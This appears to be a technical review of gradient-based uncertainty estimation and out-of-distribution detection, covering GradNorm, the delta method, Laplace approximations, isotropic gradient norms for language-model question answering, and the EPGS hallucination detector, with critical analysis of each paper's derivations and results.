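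GradNorm factors into an output term and the norm of the hidden vector. The output term is closely tied to the network's confidence, so it should be about as stable as the maximum probability, and the instability must then come mainly from the hidden norm. In some networks, familiar images have larger hidden vectors than unfamiliar ones, and multiplying by the norm helps. In others, the difference is absent or reversed, and multiplying by the norm badly degrades a decent score. The method gives users no way to tell in advance which kind of network they have.

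Recent papers still use GradNorm as a standard point of comparison, including *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on the strongest activations and their variance. However, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same name for a different measure with the opposite sign. It defines GradNorm as the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the input pixels, with the predicted label as the target, and this norm is expected to be larger for unfamiliar images. Published results for "GradNorm" may therefore not be comparable. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) applies the idea to text. It uses gradient norms of a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for placing related texts close together, to find documents that a search system was not trained to handle.

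Zhang and colleagues found no detector that performed best on every dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) later investigated why in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, comparing detectors across convolutional networks and vision transformers, four training datasets and three degrees of unfamiliarity. They related the rankings to neural collapse, a pattern in which the hidden vectors of each class bunch tightly around their average and these averages line up with the weights of the last layer. When collapse was strong, detectors that measure distance to class averages or decision boundaries performed best. When it was weaker, gradient-based scores became more competitive, as did scores that model the shape of the training features.

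Gradient scores were not the best overall. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best at detecting near-OOD images, and scores based on feature geometry did relatively better as the images became less familiar. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct a new image's features. For detecting misclassified images, simple functions of the output probabilities were best on both architectures.

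The relation between geometry and ranking was regular enough to be useful in practice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to recommend detectors for a network from eight measurements of neural collapse, without using any images unfamiliar to that network. They fitted the model on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another. Using the best detector on its shortlist, rather than any fixed detector, reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by 55% to 80%.

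## Gradient norms as estimates of parameter uncertainty

The gradient detectors for images were based mostly on the intuition that an unfamiliar input would force large changes to the weights. Bayesian statistics gives the size of a gradient a more exact meaning. It treats the trained weights as one guess among many consistent with the training data, and measures how much a prediction varies across those guesses. With two approximations, that variation reduces to the squared norm of a gradient.

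### Disagreement among plausible weights

Training ends with one setting of the weights, but other settings would have fit the data about as well. Suppose half of them give a certain answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.2. The prediction then depends on which setting training happened to reach. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more data on the subject could resolve it. If every setting gave 0.55, the average would be the same but there would be no difference between settings. The remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, perhaps because the question has more than one good answer.

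Bayesian inference describes the plausible settings by a posterior distribution, which makes a setting θ more probable the better it fits the data and the more plausible it was beforehand. Let p be the probability that the network with weights θ gives to an answer, and let y be 1 if that answer comes up and 0 if it does not. The law of total variance then gives

Var[y] = E[p(1 − p)] + Var[p],

where the average E and the variance of p run over the posterior. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. When the settings split between 0.9 and 0.2, the total of 0.2475 consists of 0.125 aleatoric and 0.1225 epistemic. When they all agree on 0.55, the whole 0.2475 is aleatoric.

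Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. A common substitute is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the network with different starting points, and compare their predictions, but this multiplies the compute needed for training.

### The delta method

The delta method estimates Var[p] from a single trained network. Let θ* be the trained weights and g the gradient of p with respect to the weights at θ*. Close to θ*, a straight-line approximation gives

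p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*).

Since p(θ*) and θ* are constants, only gᵀθ varies over the posterior, and its variance is

Var[p] ≈ gᵀ Cov g = Σᵢⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(θᵢ, θⱼ).

The gradient g measures how strongly the prediction depends on each weight, and the covariance matrix Cov measures how loosely the training data constrain the weights. The variance of the prediction depends on both. For example, if two uncorrelated weights have variances 0.01 and 1, and g = (0.3, 0.1), the variance of the prediction is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0109. More than 90% of it comes from the weight with the smaller gradient.

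Here g is the gradient of a probability, whereas most detectors so far used the gradient of a loss. If L = −log p is the loss with the model's own answer as target, then g = −p∇L, so the two gradients differ only by a factor of −p.

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) studies formulas of this type for any quantity computed from a network. Under strong conditions, including a single best setting of the weights, the approximation error shrinks faster than the variance as the training set grows. Neural networks usually violate these conditions, but the paper also shows that the formula can be interpreted without a posterior. With one choice of matrix in place of Cov, it approximates how much the prediction would vary if training examples were left out one at a time. With another, it measures how far the new input's gradient lies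 from the gradients of the training data, so it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Covariance from curvature

The Laplace approximation supplies the missing covariance by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian of the training loss. The variance is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it rises steeply. In the steep directions, even a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, so few alternatives are plausible.

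In practice most methods replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix F. To build it, one takes each training input, draws a label y from the model's own prediction, computes the gradient of log p(y) and adds up the outer products of these gradients with themselves. This needs only first derivatives, and F never has negative eigenvalues, whereas the Hessian of an imperfectly trained network can. The prior adds a second term. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains. It contributes a multiple of the identity matrix I, so that

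Cov ≈ (F + λI)⁻¹.

F has one entry for every pair of weights. For an image model with 44 million parameters, it would fill about 7,700 terabytes (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024, *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*). Practical methods therefore keep only the diagonal, only the last layer, or a compressed block for each layer.

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the leading eigenvectors instead. Their method, SCOD, estimates them in one pass over the training data. If uᵢ are the eigenvectors of F and sᵢ its eigenvalues, then for a single output

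gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g = (1/λ) [ ‖g‖² − Σᵢ (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)) (uᵢᵀg)² ].

The first term in the brackets is the squared gradient norm. The second subtracts the part of the gradient that lies in directions where the training data already tightly constrain the parameters. An input with a large gradient therefore gets a low score if that gradient resembles those of the training data.

On three regression and three classification tasks, SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the entropy of the output until Sharma and colleagues restricted it to the last 15% of the layers. They suspected that the early layers compute features common to most natural images, so the curvature in those layers is less useful for telling whether an input is unfamiliar.

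Schmitt and colleagues used a diagonal estimate, which takes less computation and can be obtained from the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. They tested it on a reduced version of GraphCast, a neural weather model, for quantities such as rainfall and wind power at particular places. Ensembles predicted the size of the forecast errors best on average, but the delta method came close and needed only one gradient.

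### Fisher scores for generative models

A generative model of images estimates the probability density of an image, but low density is a very poor test for unfamiliar images. Models trained on the objects of CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on.

Dauncey and colleagues instead used the gradient of the log-density, s. The classical measure of its size is the score statistic, sᵀF⁻¹s. Dividing by F prevents weights that always have large gradients from dominating the result. In the parts of F they could compute, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others, so they approximated F within each layer by a multiple of the identity. Each layer's statistic is then proportional to its squared gradient norm. Typical norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers, so a single norm for the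 whole network would have reflected only a few layers. They therefore fitted a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's squared norm on familiar images, and flagged images whose norms were jointly improbable under these distributions.

They compared this with the typicality test, which flags images whose density is unusually high or low. With Glow, a model that transforms images into random noise by reversible steps, the gradient score was better on most pairs of datasets. When a model trained on traffic signs was shown house numbers, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.347 for the typicality test. When a model trained on CIFAR-10 was shown faces, the gradient score reached only 0.516, compared with 0.368, but scoring images in groups of five raised it to 0.953. With diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, neither method was consistently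 better.

### Equal variance in every direction

The most drastic simplification is to assume that all weights have the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated, so that Cov = σ²I. This is the isotropy assumption. The delta method then becomes

Var[p] ≈ σ²‖g‖²,

and since σ² is the same for every input to a given model, ranking inputs requires only the squared gradient norm. In terms of the SCOD formula, isotropy keeps the first term and drops the comparison with the training data. In the two-weight example it would attribute 90% of the variance to the first weight, when that weight in fact contributes less than 10%.

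Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, argued that the assumption holds in the limit of infinite training data. By a classical theorem, the posterior in that limit is a narrow Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹/N, where N is the number of training examples. But more data shrink this Gaussian toward a point without making it rounder, and the ranking of inputs depends on its shape. Wang and Ji's bound for finite data also helps little in practice, because it becomes tight only when the number of examples far exceeds the square of the number of weights, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights.

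REGrad, the method built on this argument, still worked well as an OOD detector. It adds up squared gradient norms over the possible labels, weighted by the square root of each label's probability, gives later layers more influence, and averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the image. For a CIFAR-100 network shown house numbers, its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.801 for a Laplace approximation and 0.534 for entropy. The paper also reports a large advantage over GradNorm, but it apparently counted a high GradNorm score as a sign of unfamiliarity, the reverse of its intended use. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers, correcting the sign changes GradNorm's AUROC from 0.107 to 0.893, about level with entropy. REGrad had almost no advantage over entropy at separating the networks' right answers from their wrong ones, averaging 0.904 over four datasets compared with 0.902,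 where 1 is perfect.

### Covariance from the wrong data

For language models, the case for isotropy rests more on the lack of access to training data than on the infinite-data argument. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, point out that developers rarely release the training data, so anyone estimating F has to use other text as a proxy. A weight then appears well determined if the proxy text exercises it and free if not. They argue that this is worse than ignoring the differences between weights, because the errors depend on the choice of text.

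They first tested this on small classifiers of points in a plane. In the XOR problem, opposite quadrants belong to the same class, so uncertainty should be symmetric between the top and bottom halves. They computed one covariance from the training points in the top half and another from those in the bottom half. Each covariance lowered uncertainty in the half it was computed from and raised it in the other. The ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 0.62 with the first covariance and 4.39 with the second. Assuming isotropy gave 1.45, which is not much closer to the ideal of 1 than 0.62 is. A problem with concentric rings showed the effect more clearly, with ratios of 0.05 and 19.1 for the two covariances and 1.06 for isotropy.

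The second test used DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to sort the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts into its 20 categories. Grünefeld and colleagues computed last-layer covariances from proxy posts in one of four groups (science, computers, recreation, and politics and religion), then compared the resulting scores with those from all the proxy posts pooled. With a proxy of computer posts, the ratio of the score to the pooled score was 0.28 times its average for computer posts and 1.88 times its average for political and religious posts. Under isotropy, the equivalent figures for the four groups stayed between 0.75 and 1.25. Isotropy also reproduced the pooled ranking better than the single-topic proxies did, with a Spearman rank correlation (1 means identical order) of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962. A representative sample of all four topics did slightly better, at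 0.984. Mixing topics usually made the ratios more even across groups, but one mixture of three topics was still far more uneven than isotropy.

The set-up somewhat favoured isotropy. Each proxy used 200 posts, so its Fisher matrix could constrain at most 200 of the layer's 15,380 directions. With λ = 1, (F + λI)⁻¹ is the identity in all the others. Even the pooled reference left most directions unconstrained. The experiment shows that a narrow proxy can distort the scores, but it is weaker evidence that the true covariance of a language model is close to isotropic.

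The paper bases that claim mainly on the spectra of large networks, whose Hessians typically have a few large eigenvalues and a vast number near zero. After inversion, λ determines the variance in nearly every direction, so most of the covariance looks like I/λ. But the training data constrain the few other directions most, and the gradients of familiar inputs should tend to align with these directions, which are the ones SCOD subtracts. The approximation can therefore be accurate in nearly all directions and still misjudge inputs whose gradients lie largely in those few.

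### Agreement with Monte Carlo estimates

On small problems, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can draw many weight settings from the posterior and measure Var[p] directly. Grünefeld and colleagues preferred this to an OOD benchmark because distance from the training data does not always correspond to Bayesian uncertainty. For example, a linear classifier may have low uncertainty about a point very far from any training example if all plausible boundaries put it on the same side.

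The table gives Spearman correlations with the Monte Carlo estimates.

| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three further multiclass problems, the gradient norm scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Knowing the curvature hardly helped in classification, but it raised the Pearson correlation from 0.73 to 0.93 in nonlinear regression. The largest Hessian eigenvalue there was about 15,000 times the smallest, so equal variance was a very poor description of the posterior.

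The contrast between classification and regression suggests that isotropy may not fully explain the good classification results. A classifier's output passes through a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, which reduces both the true variance and the gradient norm wherever the network is confident. The two can therefore agree even if the assumption about the weights is wrong. A regression network has no such function at its output, so the error from that assumption appears in its uncertainty estimates.

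According to the isotropy argument, agreement should be better in larger networks. On a rings problem, the correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell unevenly to 0.66 with about 17,000, and rose to 0.87 with about a million, a pattern Grünefeld and colleagues describe as a U-shape. The smallest model has a nearly isotropic posterior, while the middle ones do not. The largest have so many more parameters than training examples that the flat directions dominate.

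They extended the test to 67 million parameters with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Rank correlations stayed at 0.96 or above throughout. The Pearson correlation fell from 0.79 in the smallest network to 0.64 at about 1,300 parameters, returned to 0.79 at 266,000, and fell again to 0.70 at the largest size, although the paper describes the trend as monotonically improving. The variational reference also assumes uncorrelated weights, which is half of the isotropy assumption. Applying the result to language models, which have billions of parameters, is an extrapolation.

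### Why confident errors get low scores

The flattening of the output has a more serious consequence for detecting errors. With two possible answers, the probability of one of them is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between their logits. Its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

g = p(1 − p)∇z and ‖g‖² = p²(1 − p)²‖∇z‖².

If the logit gradient ∇z has length 1 in every case, the score depends on confidence as follows.

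| Probability of the answer | p(1 − p) | Squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.0576 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 |

If their logit gradients are equally long, an answer with probability p = 0.99 gets a squared norm about 590 times smaller than one with p = 0.6, whether or not it is correct. To get the same squared norm, its logit gradient would have to be 24 times as long. With more than two answers, the factor p(1 − p) remains and multiplies a weighted average of the differences between the chosen answer's logit gradient and those of the other answers.

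Part of this limitation comes from the Bayesian approach itself. If the training data repeat a falsehood, every plausible setting of the weights may produce it with a probability of 0.99. Because the settings agree, the epistemic uncertainty really is low, and even a perfect covariance matrix would not reveal the error.

The rest comes from the straight-line approximation. Suppose the posterior gives the logit of the 0.99 answer a standard deviation of 3. The logit is currently about 4.6, and the probability falls to 0.20 if the logit is two standard deviations lower. The straight line has a slope of 0.0099 at the current value, so it predicts 0.93 instead. The delta method misses a real disagreement because it measures the slope where the curve is nearly flat.

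Other ways of combining gradients reduce the score less when the model is confident. In the two-answer case, REGrad's square-root weights make the score only 3.6 times smaller when the likelier answer has probability 0.99 than when it has probability 0.6, because the less likely answer still contributes a large gradient. This may help explain REGrad's good results on the CIFAR-100 network, where entropy performed close to chance.

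### Question answering

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the score on the language models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. For an answer of several tokens, they averaged the token probabilities and took the squared norm of that average's gradient, which requires one backward pass. They used the average of p(1 − p) over tokens as an aleatoric score, which requires no backward pass.

TriviaQA asks for facts with clear answers, such as the title of an autobiography. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on each score to predict correctness. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

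| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (squared gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric (p(1 − p)) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On TriviaQA, the gradient norm was close to chance and P(True) was clearly best. The researchers' explanation is that a model can recall a false fact as firmly as a true one, so parameter uncertainty has little to do with error. On TruthfulQA, the combined score did best. They suggest that these questions set a popular answer against a true one, a conflict that parameter uncertainty should reflect, and that the model also judges its own answers to them poorly.

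Most of the combined score's performance came from p(1 − p), which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.054) and made no significant difference on TriviaQA. For each token, the gradient of the probability already contains p(1 − p), so any new information in the gradient norm must come from the logit gradients. On TriviaQA, the full product did worse (0.52) than the output factor alone (0.60). GradNorm's output term was likewise more useful without the hidden norm on small image datasets.

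The averages also combine results that differ widely between models. For Phi-4, the gradient norm alone scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2, p(1 − p) alone scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA, slightly above the combination.

The scores did not transfer from one model to another. When the researchers trained the logistic regression on three models and tested it on the fourth, the gradient norm's AUROC averaged 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Adding p(1 − p) gave 0.48 and 0.45, and dividing by the squared size of the model's weights did not help. A logistic regression on a single score can only keep the ranking of answers or reverse it, so results below 0.5 mean that it learned the wrong direction. Phi-4's AUROC on TruthfulQA went from 0.63 to 0.37 because the ranking was reversed. A user would therefore need answers from their own model, already marked right or wrong,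 to find out whether large gradients go with wrong answers, the only relationship the theory allows, or with right ones.

### Laplace approximations for fine-tuned language models

Another line of work keeps the covariance but computes it for far fewer weights. Developers often adapt a language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) applies a Laplace approximation to those matrices alone. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that Laplace-LoRA approximates the exact curvature with the Fisher matrix, and approximates each layer's block of that matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the derivatives with respect to its outputs.

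This avoids two of the problems above. The developer has the fine-tuning data, so needs no proxy, and the method applies the straight-line approximation to the logits instead of the probabilities. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the logits' covariance as J Cov Jᵀ, where J is the matrix of their gradients. The method draws logits from a Gaussian with that covariance, converts each draw into probabilities and averages them. In the example of the confident answer with an uncertain logit, some draws would fall near 0.20, and the average would reflect them.

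But the posterior covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning. The original weights stay fixed, so a falsehood learned in pretraining adds no uncertainty of its own. The method still needs gradients at inference, and *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this and memory use among the method's main limitations.

The measured gains from such methods can be small. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) applied a Laplace approximation to the classification layer of BERT, an older language model, after LoRA training on multiple-choice questions. When the model could decline its least certain questions, its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher than without the approximation. More detailed curvature estimates do not always help. For models that turn texts into vectors, *Uncertainty-driven Embedding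 Convolution* (2025) found that the layer-block form of the Fisher matrix was not measurably better than its diagonal, and that including more layers brought negligible gains.

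## Sensitivity of the loss to small perturbations

When a model is confident, the gradient toward its own answer is usually small, whether the answer is right or wrong. But a confident error might differ from a confident truth in how much a small perturbation affects it. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) built a detector on this idea. They call a false answer a stubborn hallucination if the model gives it with high confidence and repeats it when asked again. They argue that the loss curves more sharply around such an answer than around a well-supported fact.

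### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the weights can move some distance from it while the loss stays low, and sharp if a small move raises the loss steeply. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, distinguish three ways to measure this: the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within a fixed margin, the highest loss within a small ball around it, and the curvature at the minimum itself. The last two are closely related. The gradient is zero at a minimum θ*, so a small step v changes the loss by

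L(θ* + v) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ vᵀHv,

where H is the Hessian. The worst step of length r follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λₘₐₓ, and raises the loss by ½λₘₐₓr².

Researchers first used flatness to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new data. New data shift the loss surface slightly, but the loss in a flat minimum should stay low. Liew and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single pieces of knowledge. A well-known fact appears in many contexts in the training text, so the model learns redundant ways to produce it, and changing some of the weights does little harm. A stubborn hallucination, in their account, comes from memorising sparse or noisy text and depends on a narrow combination of weights. They expect low-confidence errors to lie in unstable regions where training never converged.

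A model stores all its facts in one set of weights, so no fact has a minimum of its own. The hypothesis makes sense only as a claim about the loss surface for one question and one answer, near the trained weights. Those weights roughly minimise the average loss over the training data, but not necessarily the loss for any single answer. That loss, −log p, keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the surface nearly always has some slope there.

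### How EPGS works

The detector, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), needs one answer and two backward passes. The model first answers the question at a temperature so low that it almost always picks its most probable token. Asked who directed *Inception*, it might reply "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan". A separate small network then finds the named entity in the reply, here "Christopher Nolan". The loss includes only those tokens, because words such as "was directed by" are easy to predict and would dilute the signal.

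EPGS then computes the gradient g of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. It adds independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every coordinate of the question's embeddings. With the same answer as the target, it runs the model again and computes a second gradient, g′, for the same weights. The score is

S = ‖g‖₂ × (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high score marks a suspected error. The first factor is the predicted-label gradient norm that Oberdiek and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, restricted to one block. The second measures how far the noise turns the gradient.

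For example, Llama-3-8B wrongly named Oracle, rather than Ceefax, as the world's first teletext service, and that answer scored 87. Its correct answer that the troposphere is the lowest level of the atmosphere scored 20.

### The argument from noise to curvature

EPGS never computes a Hessian. Liew and colleagues argue instead that noise in the input has the same effect as a change in the weights. Let h be the hidden vector entering a linear layer of the last block, with weight matrix W. Noise in the embeddings changes h by some Δh, which changes the layer's output by WΔh. A change in the weights can produce the same output from the original h:

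ΔW = WΔh hᵀ / ‖h‖², because then ΔW h = WΔh.

The noisy input therefore gives the same loss as the clean input with altered weights. Write ν for ΔW laid out as a vector. If the clean gradient is zero, the gradient at the altered weights is approximately Hν, and

‖g′‖ ≲ λₘₐₓ‖ν‖.

A large gradient under noise would then be a sign of high curvature.

The formula for ΔW is correct, but the rest of the argument does not justify the score. It assumes that the clean gradient is zero, but EPGS multiplies the norm of that gradient by one minus a cosine, so every answer would score zero if the assumption held. The assumption is also far from true in practice. One minus a cosine is at most 2, so the clean gradient behind the score of 87 must have had a norm of at least 43.

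Moreover, the inequality bounds the length of g′, which does not affect the score. If noise made the gradient ten times as long without changing its direction, the score would be zero. Liew and colleagues respond that a large random displacement in such a high-dimensional space will probably be almost perpendicular to g and will therefore change the gradient's direction. That may be true, but it is a separate assumption about directions that does not follow from the inequality.

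Equal losses also don't guarantee equal gradients. The gradient for W is the backpropagated error δ times hᵀ. Changing the weights changes only δ, but adding noise to the input also changes hᵀ to (h + Δh)ᵀ. The two gradients agree only when Δh is small compared with h.

The noise is too large for that assumption to be safe. A deviation of 0.1 in each of thousands of coordinates adds up, although the lay summary of *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* calls the noise "tiny". On TriviaQA, the noise was 8.5 times as long as the question's embeddings in Llama-2-7B, 14 times in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B. At 14 times the length, the cosine between the noisy embeddings and the originals is about 0.07, so very little of the question is left. Liew and colleagues conclude that sharpness must be a large-scale feature of the loss surface. But the Hessian and the Taylor expansions in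 their argument describe the surface only near the starting point.

The first factor has a simpler justification. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that slope dominates curvature away from a minimum. The worst step of length r then raises the loss by about r‖g‖, so ‖g‖ already measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the weights, without any noise. But ‖g‖ also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, which is the weakness EPGS was supposed to overcome.

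### Results on confident answers

To isolate errors that a model makes consistently, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1.0 and kept only the questions whose answers agreed closely in meaning. Some of these questions had consistently right answers and others had consistently wrong ones. The researchers labelled each answer as right or wrong with BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to compare the answer with a reference answer.

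The table gives AUROCs on this subset. Length-normalised entropy averages uncertainty over tokens. Discrete semantic entropy counts how often each meaning occurs among the samples instead of adding up probabilities. P(False) reverses the P(True) scale, so that a high score indicates an error.

| Model and questions | EPGS | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | P(False) |
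|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.582 | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.626 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.536 | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.655 |

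EPGS scored highest in every row and also beat the two hidden-state methods in the comparison. It led the next-best score in the table by about 0.12 on SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia articles, but by only 0.005 to 0.03 on the other two datasets. If the filter had removed all differences in consistency, semantic entropy would score close to 0.5. The entropy scores are higher than that, with the discrete version reaching 0.761 on Natural Questions, so some of the retained answers must have been less certain than others. EPGS may have benefited from that too.

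On the complete datasets, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, including 0.973 for Llama-3-8B on SVAMP's arithmetic word problems. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70, while the entropy scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.60. The hypothesis does not obviously predict this advantage. People often repeat popular misconceptions, so they should appear in many contexts in the training data, just as well-known facts do.

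#### The choice of labels

EPGS's lead depends heavily on how the answers are marked. Liew and colleagues repeated the test on the complete datasets with SQuAD-F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. EPGS came first in 6 of the 12 combinations instead of all 12. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, it went from leading semantic entropy by 0.774 to 0.668 to trailing it by 0.717 to 0.749. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, semantic entropy rose from 0.484 to 0.751, although only the labels had changed.

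Liew and colleagues fault SQuAD-F1 for marking correct paraphrases as wrong. BERTScore may instead mark wrong answers as correct, since a wrong name can be close in meaning to the right one. No human graded the answers to show which metric is more accurate, and the results on the confident subset use only BERTScore. The reference answers are not always reliable either. In one displayed example, the question asks which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school, and the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate".

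### What the ablations suggest

If the noise probes local curvature, its size should matter. Liew and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.001 to 1 and report that performance varied by less than 2%. That holds for TriviaQA, but the variation is much larger elsewhere in their table. With Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, the AUROC fell from 0.785 at the lowest noise level to 0.738 and then to 0.692 at the default of 0.1, before rising to 0.798 at the highest. On Natural Questions it ranged from 0.695 to 0.779, again with its lowest value at the default. The default therefore understates how well EPGS can perform on these two datasets, but it is hard to see why a measure of local curvature should get worse and then better as the noise grows a thousandfold.

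They also replaced the Gaussian noise with other disturbances. Dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the network's internal values, gave AUROCs within 0.01 of EPGS in all six tests. They take this as proof that disturbing the input is equivalent to disturbing the parameters. But adding a blank space to the prompt, which hardly disturbs anything, also gave AUROCs within 0.03 of EPGS in every test.

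One explanation is that much of the ranking comes from ‖g‖, which doesn't depend on the disturbance. Liew and colleagues don't report how well ‖g‖ performs on its own, so this is a conjecture. The second factor must contribute something, because paraphrasing the question lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.09 and the noise level mattered on some datasets. The results for the prefix "Please answer this:" match those for Gaussian noise to four decimal places in all six tests, so one set is probably a copying error.

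The entity mask accounts for part of the advantage over entropy. Without it, EPGS for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.692 to 0.633 on SQuAD and from 0.695 to 0.613 on Natural Questions, both below the best entropy score. A fairer comparison would apply the same mask to the competing methods, for example by using the probability of the entity's tokens. The results also depended on which model picked out the entities. When Llama-3-8B did this instead of the small network, EPGS for Llama-2-7B rose to 0.769 on SQuAD and 0.752 on Natural Questions but fell on TriviaQA. When Llama-3-8B was also the model under test, EPGS fell on all three datasets.

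### The Hessian check

Liew and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly on 50 true and 50 false answers from TriviaQA, all of which Llama-3-8B gave with a probability above 80%. They estimated λₘₐₓ for each answer by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, without forming the full matrix, until the vector lines up with the top eigenvector. The average λₘₐₓ was 2.5 times as large for the false answers as for the true ones. The correlation between λₘₐₓ and the EPGS score was 0.855.

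Similar techniques work on much larger models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) cites estimates of the whole range of eigenvalues for models of 10 to 70 billion parameters. Repeating this calculation for every question would still be slow, so a faster substitute would be useful.

The check has a possible confounder, however, because curvature depends on confidence. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that z is the difference between their logits, and that z is roughly linear in the weights. For an answer with probability p, the loss −log p then has

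‖g‖ = (1 − p)‖∇z‖ and λₘₐₓ = p(1 − p)‖∇z‖².

Both quantities grow with 1 − p and with the length of ∇z, so they should correlate strongly even if neither is related to memorisation. With a threshold of 80%, 1 − p can still vary widely. If true answers had a probability of 0.95 and false ones 0.86, with equal ∇z, the curvature would be 2.5 times as large for the false ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same effect in classifiers. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights makes it more confident and drives the loss and sharpness toward zero without changing its decisions. They measured sharpness with and without a correction that brings all logits to a common scale. The Hessian check doesn't make this correction or match true and false answers by probability, so it doesn't show whether errors are sharper at equal confidence.

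One ablation suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation. If it were, the gradient of the output layer should work about as well as any other, because it contains the prediction error p − t directly. With Llama-2-7B, however, EPGS computed from that layer scored 0.510 on SQuAD and 0.493 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.692 and 0.695 from the last transformer block. Most of what the score responds to on these datasets therefore comes from inside the last block.

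### Memorised errors and rare facts

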